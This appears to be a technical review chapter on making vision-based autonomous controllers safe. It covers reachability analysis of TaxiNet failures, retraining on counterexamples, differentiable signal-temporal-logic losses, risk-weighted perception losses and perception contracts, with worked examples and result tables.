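### Mining failures by reachability analysis

Random tests were enough for TaxiNet because nearly half of them failed. Somil Bansal's group at the University of Southern California instead calculates which starting states lead to failure. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) introduced the method, and *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) used it for retraining. The group also tested TaxiNet, but with a laxer requirement that the aircraft stay on the runway, which at one airport meant within 10 m of the centreline.

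Let $l(x)$ be the distance from a state $x$ to the nearest failure, with a negative value once the aircraft is off the runway. The smallest value of $l$ during a run is the satisfaction margin for "always on the runway". The method computes this margin, $V$, for every starting state. It relies on a simple relation, shown here in discrete steps, where $x'$ is the state that follows $x$:

$$V(x,t) = \min\big\{\,l(x),\; V(x',\,t+1)\,\big\}$$

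The margin from now on is the smaller of the present distance and the margin from the next state, $x'$. To find $x'$, the program renders the camera image at $x$, passes it to TaxiNet and applies the resulting steering command. This takes one image per state instead of a complete run. Another neural network then learns a function $V$ that satisfies the continuous-time version of this relation. States where $V$ is zero or negative form the unsafe set.

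The calculation took about 15 hours. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated that simulating a million runs one by one would have taken 70 days. But the result isn't a proof, because $V$ is a learned approximation.

The unsafe set showed that, from one starting position, TaxiNet left the runway in the morning but not at night. In daylight, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, but at night the marking was too dark to see.

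Chakraborty and colleagues also compared the unsafe set with the states in which TaxiNet's estimates were far off. The aircraft recovered from some large errors, but some small ones grew until the aircraft left the runway. Changing the threshold for a "large" error didn't make the two sets match. This is good evidence for selecting training images by their effect on the system.

The researchers took images from the unsafe set on one runway, duplicated them so they would carry enough weight, and added them to the original data for retraining. The unsafe set then shrank by 20%, and the average error of the estimates on a second runway fell by 10%.

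But some starting states on the second runway got worse. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns from new data. Other failures on that runway involved another runway merging from the right, which the added images had not shown. They ran only one cycle and did not report a comparison with adding ordinary images. In the same study, a monitor that slowed the aircraft whenever an image looked dangerous reduced the unsafe set by 42% without changing TaxiNet.

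### Why targeted images can backfire

When the number of training images is fixed, adding images of one place leaves fewer of another. In the targeted TaxiNet set, the share of images from 400 to 1,200 m along the runway fell from 40% to 10%. This drop may explain why the aircraft did worse away from the intersection, and Fremont and colleagues suggest that larger training sets might help.

Removing images cannot explain the drop to 73%, because in that experiment they only added images. The added scenes came from a 200 m stretch of a 2,000 m runway, which raised that stretch's share of the training set from about 10% to 25%, while the tests remained evenly spread. Training reduces the average error over the training set, so the network may have become less accurate elsewhere as it improved at the intersection, where the usual markings are missing. This explanation is incomplete, because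 about 95% of the scenes found by the cross-entropy method also lay within a 400 m stretch around the intersection, and adding those did not reduce success below 82%.

Some failures also depend on a sequence of images, which training on individual images doesn't take into account. Suppose TaxiNet's position estimate is always 2 m too far to the left. The controller then holds the aircraft about 2 m to the right of the centreline, which violates the requirement. If the error instead alternates quickly between 2 m left and 2 m right, the steering corrections largely cancel out. The average size of the error is the same in both cases, so a loss computed image by image is the same too.

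In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to diagnose such failures before generating new scenes. They describe a driving model that, because it is uncertain, steers only slightly left in each frame and never turns far enough to avoid an oncoming car. A search that records only the collision would treat this the same as a failure to detect the car. SPHINX therefore records which parts of the image influenced the decision, how uncertain the model was and how its commands changed between frames. A vision-language model diagnoses the failure from this record, and a language model writes new scenes that target the same weakness.

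The table shows the average share of dangerous scenes that four driving models completed without an infraction, before and after retraining. ChatScene and LLM-Attacker are earlier scene generators that also use language models but don't analyse the driving model's decisions in this way.

| Driving model | Before | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22% | 42% | 58% | 86% |
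| TransFuser | 31% | 50% | 65% | 88% |
| TCP | 37% | 54% | 70% | 93% |
| RAP-ResNet | 31% | 53% | 68% | 92% |

These are large gains, but the test scenes came from the same three generators as the training scenes, and the table doesn't cover ordinary driving. Fremont and colleagues discovered the setback with the intersection images only because they tested the whole runway under all conditions.

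### Whether repeated cycles converge

In practice, the cycle of searching and retraining is not guaranteed to end, because light and position vary continuously and retraining can make the network fail on scenes it used to handle. The cycle would be certain to end if there were a finite number of scenes and each retrained network handled every scene collected so far. Each search would then find either a new scene or nothing, and the scenes would eventually run out.

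*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) proved that repair by counterexamples terminates for some simpler kinds of model and showed that it need not terminate in a general setting. Whether it terminates for neural networks remained open.

The 2018 experiments with misread pictures remain the longest series covered here. Generating the misread pictures for the first three cycles took 6, 14 and 26 hours, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth after more than 50. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose slightly over the three cycles. They regard the growing search time as an informal sign of increasing assurance. That is reasonable for scenes their generator can draw, but it had only 35 backgrounds and 36 car models, and they stopped without learning whether the search would eventually find no more misread pictures.

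Starting from a good network seems to matter. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that without a good initial network, counterexamples accumulated until training failed. When the controller already worked from almost every starting state, training on counterexamples could remove the remaining errors. TaxiNet is a different kind of network, but it failed in nearly half its runs, which made it a much less promising starting point.

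*RefineFly* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trains a drone to follow spoken-style instructions to find an object. The training program keeps a list of failed tasks and regularly retries them with the current network. It removes a task once the drone succeeds, or after a set number of failed retries, and puts it back if the drone later fails it again. To limit forgetting, training also penalises large departures from an earlier version of the network.

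This raised the success rate by 3.1 to 8.4 percentage points on three test sets. As with TaxiNet, coverage improved results more dependably than the failure list did. Sampling rare environments more evenly improved performance overall, while the benefit of the failure list varied between test sets. The cycle can end with some tasks unsolved, because the program stops attempting them.

In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), improvement on known failures carried over only partly to unseen scenes. Retraining cut failure rates by 43% and 100% in two settings on the scenes used for tuning, but by only 30% to 37.5% on unseen scenes. The car's mean acceleration on the unseen scenes also fell by 98% and 131%. A fall of more than 100% means the average changed sign, so some of the added safety may have come from slowing down.

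The choice of scenes matters too. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) found that training only on dangerous scenes with a safe way out worked better than training on unrestricted ones. The car trained this way still crashed in 14.79% of runs under normal conditions.

Training for too long can teach a car to stop and stay stopped, which avoids many collisions. *ScenePilot* (2026) deals with this by saving the network at intervals and choosing the version with the fewest collisions among those that complete more than 30% of the route. This rules out a car that barely moves, but one that stops a third of the way along the route could still be chosen. With a requirement to make progress, like the one suggested for the junction example, a search would count such a car as a failure.

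## Putting the requirement into the training loss

Retraining on failures changes which images a network learns from, but the loss still scores each image separately. A developer can instead build the loss from the system-level requirement. For a control network, the loss can be the margin by which a simulated run satisfies the requirement. This is harder for a perception network, so researchers have weighted each perception error by the harm it does later in the loop.

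### From the margin back to the weights

*Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (2023) trains a control network by repeating four steps:

1. Sample some starting states.
2. Simulate a run from each, with the network choosing the commands.
3. Compute the satisfaction margin of each run.
4. Calculate how the margin would change with each of the network's weights, and adjust the weights to raise it.

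The fourth step works backwards from the margin through the vehicle's positions and the commands to the weights. For example, suppose a controller has a single weight, $w$, and brakes a car at $w$ m/s². The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 41 m from an obstacle. It needs $200/w$ metres to stop and must stay at least 2 m away, so its margin is $39 - 200/w$. With $w = 5$, the margin is −1 m. The derivative, $200/w^2$, is 8, so braking 1 m/s² harder would add roughly 8 m to the margin. Raising $w$ to 5.2 brings the margin to 0.54 m, so the car meets the requirement.

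For many runs, the loss can be the negative of the average margin. *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses this loss and adds a cost for the commands. But an average can hide a failure. If 999 runs have a margin of 5 m and one has −3 m, the average is still 4.99 m. Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2020), in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a hinge loss instead, here for a run with margin $m$ and a target margin $m_0$:

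$$\max(0,\; m_0 - m)$$

With a target of 0.5 m, the 999 good runs contribute nothing and the bad one contributes 3.5, so training concentrates on the failure.

A low loss does not guarantee safety. Even a loss of zero shows only that the system met the requirement in simulation from the sampled starting states, and a starting state between two samples may still lead to a collision. To cover every starting state in a region, the loss has to be computed from proven bounds on the system's behavior.

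The fourth step also needs a differentiable model of the vehicle's motion. When the dynamics are unknown, *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) trains a second network on recorded runs to predict the next state. It then averages the margin over many random variants of that network, so the controller depends less on any one variant's errors.

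### Smoothing the minimum

The gradient of the exact margin comes from a single instant, so most methods use the smooth minimum from Zeng and colleagues' scenario search, here with $k$ in place of $1/\zeta$:

$$-\frac{1}{k}\,\log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-k x_i}$$

For the values 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0 with $k = 10$, this gives about 0.99, while the true minimum is 1.0. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020) prove in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* that the result is never above the true minimum and at most $\log(n)/k$ below it. The error is largest when all $n$ values are equal, because the sum is then $n$ times a single term.

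| $k$ | Smooth minimum | Largest possible error | Share of the gradient from 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 51%, 42%, 7% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 88%, 12%, almost 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 | almost 100%, 0%, 0% |

A small $k$ spreads the gradient over the run but makes the computed margin less accurate. Increasing $k$ improves the accuracy but concentrates the gradient on a few moments again. A common compromise is to start with a small $k$ and raise it during training. The right value also depends on the units, since $k = 10$ for margins in metres is equivalent to $k = 0.01$ for margins in millimetres. The setting of 500 in *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* therefore can't simply be copied to another problem.

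"Eventually" and "or" need a smooth maximum, and here the matching formula errs on the dangerous side. If a car misses a target by 0.05 m at all three instants when it could have reached it, the three margins are −0.05. With $k = 10$ the smooth maximum is +0.06, so the loss treats a violation as a success. Gilpin and colleagues replace this formula with a weighted average that never exceeds the true maximum:

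$$\frac{\sum_i x_i\, e^{k x_i}}{\sum_i e^{k x_i}}$$

For the three equal values, it gives exactly −0.05. With this change, a positive smooth margin proves that the simulated run satisfies the formula. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) compares four such smooth margins and derives error bounds for each one on a given formula, which helps a developer choose $k$.

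### STLCG and STLCG++

Working out these derivatives by hand would be tedious for a long formula, so Leung and colleagues wrote STLCG, a program that converts any STL formula into a computation graph. The graph represents the formula as a network of simple operations, which lets standard deep-learning software compute the gradients.

For the braking run with margins of 10, 5, 2, 1 and 1.5 m, STLCG calculates "always" by starting at the last reading and moving backwards, keeping the smallest margin so far. This gives 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1.5 m, the smallest margin from each step onwards. For "eventually always", it takes the largest of these, 1.5 m.

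Going through the run one step at a time is slow. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) computes all the steps at once. It copies the run into a table with one column for each starting time, masks the entries outside the formula's time window and takes the minimum of every column in parallel. In tests with runs of up to 512 steps, this cut computing time on a graphics processor by about 85% or 95%, depending on the software library. The parallel method also suits the weighted average of Gilpin and colleagues, which becomes very inaccurate when applied step by step.

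The table takes more memory, though, because its size grows with the square of the run's length, or with the cube for "until". On a CPU, computing "until" with one of the two libraries took about nine times as long as with STLCG.

STLCG++ can also adjust the time window in a formula. In one example, a robot had to stay in a region from 14% to 82% of the way through its run. The optimiser shortened this window to 37% to 84%, although the loss rewarded longer windows. Adjusting the window helps when a planner's first guess at the timing is poor. If the formula is a safety requirement, however, training could relax the requirement instead of improving the controller.

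Other researchers have addressed the correctness and scope of such tools. In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) formally prove that their smooth margin and its derivative are correct, and generate the program automatically from the proof. In *Differentiable SpaTiaL*, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of tool to the outlines of objects. This would matter for lane keeping, where the side of the car reaches the line well before its middle does. Ordinary geometry software checks whether shapes overlap using yes-or-no branches that interrupt the gradient, so Luo and colleagues replace them with smooth approximations.

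### Gradients over long runs

The gradient passes through the vehicle's motion once for every step of a run, and each step multiplies it by some factor. Over 100 steps, which is ten seconds of driving at ten steps a second, a factor of 0.9 shrinks a command's influence on the state to about 0.00003 of its original size, so early commands barely affect training. With a factor of 1.1, the influence grows about 14,000-fold, and early commands outweigh everything else.

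One remedy, an algorithm called SHAC, cuts the run into short segments and trains a second network to estimate how well the rest of the run will go. That estimate uses only the current state, but an STL margin generally depends on what has already happened. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) therefore uses linear temporal logic, which is similar to STL but is built from true-or-false statements. A program can translate its formulas into an automaton, whose state records how far the task has progressed. The second network receives this state along with the robot's own, so its estimate can account for what has already happened.

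However, a true-or-false reward gives no gradient. In an example from Bozkurt and colleagues, a car travelling at 10 m/s must stop in a parking area 10 to 20 m ahead without entering the grass beyond it. Any constant braking rate between 2.5 and 5 m/s² works. At 2.4 m/s² the car stops 0.8 m inside the grass, and braking slightly harder leaves the reward at zero. Bozkurt and colleagues replace each statement with a probability:

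$$\Pr(\text{statement holds}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Here $g$ is the amount by which the statement holds, so "more than 20 m ahead" gets a probability of 69% at 20.8 m and 67% at 20.7 m. The automaton can then be partly in several states at once, and the reward changes smoothly.

The experiments used four simulated robots. One was a cart with a hinged pole, which had to limit its speed, keep returning to a central area and move the tip of the pole to two heights in order. The others were walking robots that had to stay upright, speed up and then stop. The scores run from 0 to 1 and approximate the probability of satisfying the formula. PPO and SAC are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms that don't use the simulator's gradients.

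| Robot | SHAC and a variant, with gradients | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with pole | Above 0.8 within 20 million steps | One of five trials failed | All five trials failed |
| One-legged | Above 0.8 within 20 million steps | Needed 100 million steps | One trial got stuck |
| Two-legged | Above 0.9 | Fell short after 100 million steps | Got stuck at low scores |
| Four-legged | Close to the best possible score, quickly | Fell short | Fell short |

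Bozkurt and colleagues also trained the gradient-based algorithms with the original true-or-false reward, and these algorithms mostly did worse than PPO and SAC. PPO and SAC did equally well with either reward. The gain therefore requires both a smooth reward and an algorithm that uses its gradient. A score of 0.8 or 0.9 is good for learning a difficult task but would be far too low for a requirement such as never hitting a pedestrian. The robots also received their exact positions and speeds, so the experiments did not test perception.

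### Planning from camera images

*Bridging Perception and Planning* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds images to the network's input. The network receives pictures from several cameras that together cover a simulated factory, along with an STL formula such as "reach zone B between steps 14 and 28", and returns a path of 80 points. The loss compares this path with an expert's, penalises collisions and impossible movements, and adds a hinge term for the satisfaction margin. A run succeeds if it satisfies the formula, avoids collisions and is physically possible.

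| Planner | Familiar layout | Three unfamiliar layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 61.5% | 7.5%, 8.6%, 12.6% |
| Transformer with specialised subnetworks | 71.0% | 7.9%, 6.7%, 14.0% |
| Plain transformer, with path repair | 77.9% | 12.5%, 12.9%, 19.3% |
| Specialised subnetworks, with path repair | 88.0% | 13.7%, 10.8%, 23.0% |

The repair step is a conventional search program that replans any stretch of the path that collides or violates the formula. It added 17 points to the better network's result in the familiar layout, more than the specialised subnetworks did.

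The table doesn't show how much the margin term helped, because the networks differ only in their architecture. The target margin affected the success rate, which was 66.7% for a target of 0, 71.0% for 0.2 and 62.0% for 1.0. The sharpness $k$ also affected it, with rates of 55% for $k = 1$, 71% for the standard setting of 300 and 68% for 10,000.

Success rates of 7% to 14% without repair suggest that the network relied heavily on the familiar layout, although Ye and colleagues read their successful examples in new layouts as evidence that it understands scenes and hasn't memorised a map. A high margin during training helps little if the network later misjudges where zone B is.

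The margin also applies to the planned path, which a robot may not follow exactly. *Scaling Safe Multi-Agent Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Eappen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for the distance between the planned path and the one the robot actually takes. The paper's method planned for up to 32 robots that had to visit places in order without colliding, and its reported success rate was 65% better on average than that of a conventional optimiser. In one test, the optimiser took 211 seconds to plan for five robots with one waypoint each, and ran out of time when each had two.

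### Weighting perception errors by their harm

Ye and colleagues' network reads its images once, before the robot moves, so training can ignore how a different path would have changed them. Training in a closed loop must account for this effect, because any change to the detector also changes the next image. Computing the gradient through that link requires the derivative of every pixel with respect to the car's position. Ordinary rendering software doesn't provide useful derivatives, because a pixel at the edge of an obstacle switches abruptly from road to obstacle. Developers must use a differentiable renderer or replace the renderer with a learned model that approximates it.

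Corso and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the harm of each error before training, without any images. They use the same risk function as in their graded region of uncertainty. Its full definition is

$$\rho_\alpha(s, \epsilon) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[Z(s,\epsilon)\big]$$

$Z$ is the future cost, which is random because later errors are. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average of the worst outcomes. With $\alpha = 0.9$ it averages the worst tenth, and with $\alpha = 0$ it averages all of them. The training loss adds this risk to the usual loss $L$, which compares the estimate $\hat{s}$ with the true state:

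$$L_R(s,\hat{s}) = L(s,\hat{s}) + \lambda\,\rho_\alpha(s,\,\hat{s}-s)$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets the weight on the risk. The first term penalises all errors, and the second pushes the remaining errors in the less dangerous direction.

They tested the method on a camera system that looks for other aircraft, so that a controller can climb or descend out of the way. A detector either finds the aircraft or misses it, which again gives no gradient. Corso and colleagues therefore use the network's confidence $\hat{p}$ to mix the two risks:

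$$\hat{p}\,\rho_\alpha(s, 0) + (1-\hat{p})\,\rho_\alpha(s, 1)$$

Here 0 means a detection and 1 means a miss. If a miss has a risk of 130 and a detection has a risk of 50, raising the confidence by 0.1 lowers the loss by $8\lambda$.

Each detector was trained on 10,000 simulated images and then tested in 1,000 encounters that would all have ended in a near-collision without evasive action. The results are averages over three detectors of each kind.

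| Training | Near-collisions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Baseline | 78% | 38% |
| Risk term in the loss | Slightly fewer | 82% | 37% |
| More images from states where errors are risky | 33% fewer | 77% | 39% |
| Both | 37% fewer | 79% | 39% |

Recall, the share of aircraft detected, hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at recall would have missed the improvement. The better detectors found aircraft when there was still just enough time to avoid them.

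Most of the gain came from choosing the images, not from the new loss. The loss alone helped much more in a simpler experiment with a pendulum, which stayed up for an average of 492 steps out of a possible 500, compared with 234 under the standard loss. A likely reason is that an error in the pendulum's angle can be more or less dangerous depending on its direction, whereas missing an aircraft has no safer direction, and the standard loss already discourages misses. The 492 came from the best of five settings of $\alpha$, and the worst reached 391. Corso and colleagues suspect that a very high $\alpha$ makes failure look inevitable everywhere, so the loss no longer rewards accuracy.

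Two assumptions limit the method's use in cars. It treats false alarms as harmless, but a phantom obstacle can make a car brake in front of traffic. It also requires each perception error to depend only on the current state, which rules out object trackers that remember earlier frames. Corso and colleagues say that their method gives no safety guarantee and that its detectors still need separate testing.

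Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, apply a related idea to road traffic. They estimate how critical each pedestrian is and use this score in the detector's loss. Two common detectors trained this way missed fewer critical pedestrians without getting worse at detecting the others. They tested the detectors on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, where a missed pedestrian can't change what the car does next, so the results don't show how many collisions the loss would prevent.

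*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) measures the harm of a perception error by its effect on the planner. It splits the error into a part that changes how the planner compares possible actions and a part that doesn't. The method evaluates finished perception systems, but the first part could in principle also serve as a training loss.

### When the controller changes

All these weights depend on the controller. For the car that travels at 20 m/s and must detect an obstacle from 27 m, misses just before that point matter most. If an update halves the car's braking rate to 4 m/s², it must detect the obstacle from 52 m. If the cost counts only whether the requirement holds, the risk weight at 27 m then falls to nearly zero, because the car can no longer meet the requirement from there. A detector trained with the old weights would be most accurate at distances where detection now comes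 too late.

The effect of perception errors can depend just as much on the planner. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) measured how switching to a detector that uses more compute affects safety on recorded traffic scenes. For a simple planner called IDM, the switch changed the safety score in only 5 of 1,440 situations. For another published planner, PDM-Closed, it changed the score often, but 44% of those changes were for the worse. Weights calculated for PDM-Closed would therefore be of little use to IDM, and even a generally better detector can make a given planner less safe.

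Updating the weights takes much less time than training the detector with them. In the aircraft study, solving for the risk took under 10 seconds, but training the detector took about 11 hours, and a new controller would also require a new selection of images. A manufacturer could avoid some of this work by averaging the risk over several likely controllers, though the weights would then fit each controller less well.

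### Resistance to attack

Corso and colleagues didn't test whether their detectors resist adversarial examples, and neither did Ye and colleagues with their planner. The nearest evidence is discouraging. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) first tuned a driving system until 100 random samples of typical perception errors caused no collision in any scenario. A search for harmful errors still found some in a variety of scenarios. This isn't surprising, since 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and an attacker looks for those failures. But the search altered the detector's output directly, and a real attacker might not be able to produce all of these errors by changing an image.

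A high $\alpha$ doesn't solve this, because it prepares the detector for unlucky sequences of errors from the assumed distribution, while an attacker can cause errors that have almost no probability under that distribution. A developer could put the risk-weighted loss $L_R$ inside adversarial training, so that the inner search looks for image changes that cause dangerous errors, not just large ones. This would focus the defence on those errors but also make it depend on the controller.

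## Turning a system requirement into a requirement on the network

Risk weights steer a network away from its most harmful errors, but they don't limit how large an error may be, and a proof of safety needs such a limit. A formal definition of the correct output for every image can't supply it, because a pedestrian is as hard to define in terms of pixels as the car that Seshia discussed. Industry practitioners interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) also had difficulty specifying requirements in advance and breaking large requirements down into smaller ones.

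An easier question is how wrong an estimate can be before the car becomes unsafe. The answer depends on the controller and the car's motion, which engineers can describe exactly.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract $M$ assigns to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of permitted estimates. Let $R$ be a set of safe states. Miao and colleagues define a contract by two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state in $R$, and in every environment within a stated range, the network's estimate lies in $M(x)$.
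- **Correctness:** from every state in $R$, any estimate in $M(x)$ leads the controller to a command that keeps the next state in $R$.

If both hold, a car that starts in $R$ never leaves it. Its first estimate is permitted, so its next state is in $R$, and the same argument applies at every later step. This covers intermittent errors, which the two constant detectors used to define the region of uncertainty can miss.

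$R$ contains only states from which the car would stay safe with perfect perception, so it is usually smaller than the set of states that meet the requirement.

The contract must be correct and the network must conform to it, and it is difficult to meet both conditions at once. Every network conforms to a contract that permits all estimates, but such a contract is rarely correct. Permitting only the true value makes the contract correct, but then no real camera network conforms to it.

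### The lane-offset example

Let $e$ now stand for a car's offset from the lane centre in metres, and $w$ for the perception error, so the estimate is $e + w$. At each step the controller removes half of the estimated offset. The next offset is

$$e - 0.5\,(e + w) = 0.5\,e - 0.5\,w$$

The car is safe while $|e| \le 1$. The worst errors have the opposite sign to the offset, because the car then seems closer to the centre than it is, or even on the other side. In that case the next offset has size $0.5|e| + 0.5|w|$, which is at most 1 if

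$$|w| \le 2 - |e|$$

The tolerable error is 2 m at the centre of the lane and 1 m at the edge of the safe set. Now compare two networks whose largest errors change steadily between the centre and the edge:

| Network | Largest error at the centre | Largest error at the edge | Stays within the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 m | 0.5 m | Yes |
| B | 0.6 m | 1.2 m | No |

Network B has the smaller worst error, but it can push a car at the edge out to 1.1 m. Adversarial training typically uses a single radius for all images, which limits changes to pixels rather than errors in the estimate. A single limit on the error would also work poorly, because it would have to be 1 m everywhere to protect the car at the edge, and network A would fail it despite being safe.

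Even the bound $2 - |e|$ is stricter than necessary, because it limits errors equally in both directions. The exact condition is $|e - w| \le 2$. At an offset of 1 m, this permits errors from −1 m to +3 m, since overestimating the offset only makes the car steer back harder.

### Building contracts from data

For a real car, the contract has to take account of how the network actually errs, which engineers can learn only from data. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, did this for a simulated electric vehicle that found its lane with a network called LaneNet. They divided the possible offsets and headings into 40, 80 or 160 cells and built a bound for each cell in four steps:

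1. Collect at least 300 images with the true offset and heading, and run the network on them.
2. Fit a linear formula, plus a constant, that predicts the network's estimate from the true values. This captures any consistent bias.
3. Find the estimate closest to the prediction that would make the car break the requirement.
4. Permit only estimates closer to the prediction than that one.

Together the cells form a piecewise-affine contract that is correct by construction. A program that checks C code confirmed this for the controller and a model of the car's motion. With the finest division, more than 90% of test estimates conformed to the contract in several cells, but very few did in a band of cells running through the centre.

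The band came from the requirement Hsieh and colleagues had chosen, that a combined measure of offset and heading error must never grow from one step to the next. When they used other measures of error, the band moved or shrank to a spot. In the lane-offset example, a similar requirement would be that $|e|$ never grows, which holds if $|w| \le |e|$. The car could then misjudge its position by up to 1 m at the edge but not at all at the centre, the reverse of the first contract. Both contracts keep the car within 1 m of the centre. A safe network may therefore conform poorly because the developer chose an unsuitable requirement.

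A contract can also be a decision tree, which sorts states using yes-or-no questions and gives a bound at the end of each branch. One question is enough for the lane-offset example. If the car is within 0.5 m of the centre, the tree permits errors of up to 1.5 m, and otherwise up to 1 m. The tree is easy to read and its bound never exceeds $2 - |e|$, but it rejects some harmless errors.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, start from the network's estimates and fit a contract wide enough to contain a chosen share of them. Their program then calculates whether the vehicle could violate its requirement while the estimates stay inside the contract. If it could, the program splits the set of starting states, removes the environments in which the network errs most, and fits a new contract. It repeats these steps until the requirement holds in the remaining environments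 or it finds starting states that lead to a violation.

They tried this on a simulated aircraft landing by camera and on a drone flying through gates.

| System | Estimates inside the contract | Violations in accepted environments | Violations in removed environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing aircraft | 92.4% | 0 of 30 runs | 8 of 10 runs |
| Drone | 72.4% | 0 of 20 runs | 19 of 20 runs |

The removed environments also showed a weakness that a developer might not have expected. At some sun angles, the network failed in nearly normal daylight because glare hid the runway features it relied on. The same sun angles helped it in dimmer light.

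### Weakest assumptions on perception

Developers fit the contracts above to a particular network. For the taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues instead calculated the weakest assumption, which depends only on the rest of the system. In the lane-offset example, the weakest assumption is $|e - w| \le 2$ at every step.

The full assumption describes sequences of estimates, which makes it awkward to test on single images, so a second algorithm extracts a list of acceptable estimates for each true state. For example, if the aircraft is well to the right of the centre line and pointing right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable: the correct one, "in the centre, pointing right" and "on the right, pointing straight". All three make the controller turn left, the only safe command in that state. If the aircraft is on the right but pointing straight, six estimates are acceptable,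 because only a right turn is dangerous. A network whose estimates are always on these lists also satisfies the full assumption.

A monitor usually can't use these lists during operation because it doesn't know the true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute another assumption that refers only to the estimates, which is stricter because it must reject any sequence that might be unsafe. Using error rates from 11,108 images, they calculated that the probability of a network's estimates breaking this assumption approaches 100% as the run gets longer, though much more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. A monitor that stops the aircraft whenever the estimates break the assumption would almost certainly stop it eventually, often when there is no real danger.

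A developer may prefer a few overall performance figures to a list for every state. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulator to estimate which combinations of figures, such as a camera's detection probability and field of view, keep the system's failure probability below a threshold. For a pendulum balanced by camera, simulating every combination on a grid took 4.41 million runs. A statistical model that learns from neighbouring combinations identified most of the acceptable ones after 5,000 runs. These results are estimates, not proofs, and an overall figure can't distinguish network A from network B by where their errors occur.

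### Requirements on control networks

A control network often receives a few numbers instead of an image, which makes its requirement much easier to state and to prove. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, derive the requirement from a proof about the vehicle. They write that proof in differential dynamic logic, the formal language of the proof checker KeYmaera X. The method has three steps:

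1. Define which commands are allowed in each state, and prove that any controller that keeps to them is safe for an unlimited time.
2. Convert this set of allowed commands, called a control envelope, into a formula that relates the state to the command.
3. Prove that the network's command satisfies the formula in every state of the safe set.

The proof in the first step then also applies to the network, for a journey of any length. The third step doesn't involve the vehicle's motion, so a program that analyses only the network can carry it out.

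Teuber and colleagues illustrate the method with a car approaching another that drives at constant speed. A simple version of the formula shows how it works. Let $p$ be the gap, $v$ the closing speed, $B$ the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed and $T$ the time between decisions. The car may raise its closing speed at a rate $a \ge 0$ if it could still avoid a collision by braking from the next decision onwards:

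$$p > vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2B}$$

With a closing speed of 10 m/s, a decision every second and $B$ = 5 m/s², a gap of 25 m allows any acceleration $a$ below about 1.86 m/s². At a gap of 20 m, the car must slow down. The network can optimise comfort or energy use within these limits.

The formula contains squared terms, but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues wrote a program that approximates the curves with straight pieces, passes the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier, and then checks exactly whether each apparent violation is real.

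They applied it to eight networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one for each previous piece of advice. When the other aircraft was flying level, two networks were safe and six were not. In one failure, the previous advice was to climb and the network then advised a descent, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. Even the two safe networks had counterexamples when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. In another experiment, a network that steered an airship performed very well on average, but the analysis showed that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its input space.

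The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 units, far fewer than a typical camera network. The guarantee also assumes that the control network receives the true distance and speed. If these are instead estimated from camera images, the network's command must be safe for every true state that the perception contract allows for a given estimate, so fewer commands are permitted.

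### Using a contract in reverse while driving

A moving car knows its estimate $y$ but not its true state. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract in reverse, to find every state that could have produced the estimate:

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{\,x : y \in M(x)\,\}$$

Their program picks the riskiest of these states in $R$ and gives the controller the readings it would receive in that state. For example, if the camera reports a car 40 m ahead and the true distance could be anything from 32 to 45 m, the controller acts as if the car were 32 m ahead. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes a similar method that converts an estimate into a range of possible errors, which the controller allows for.

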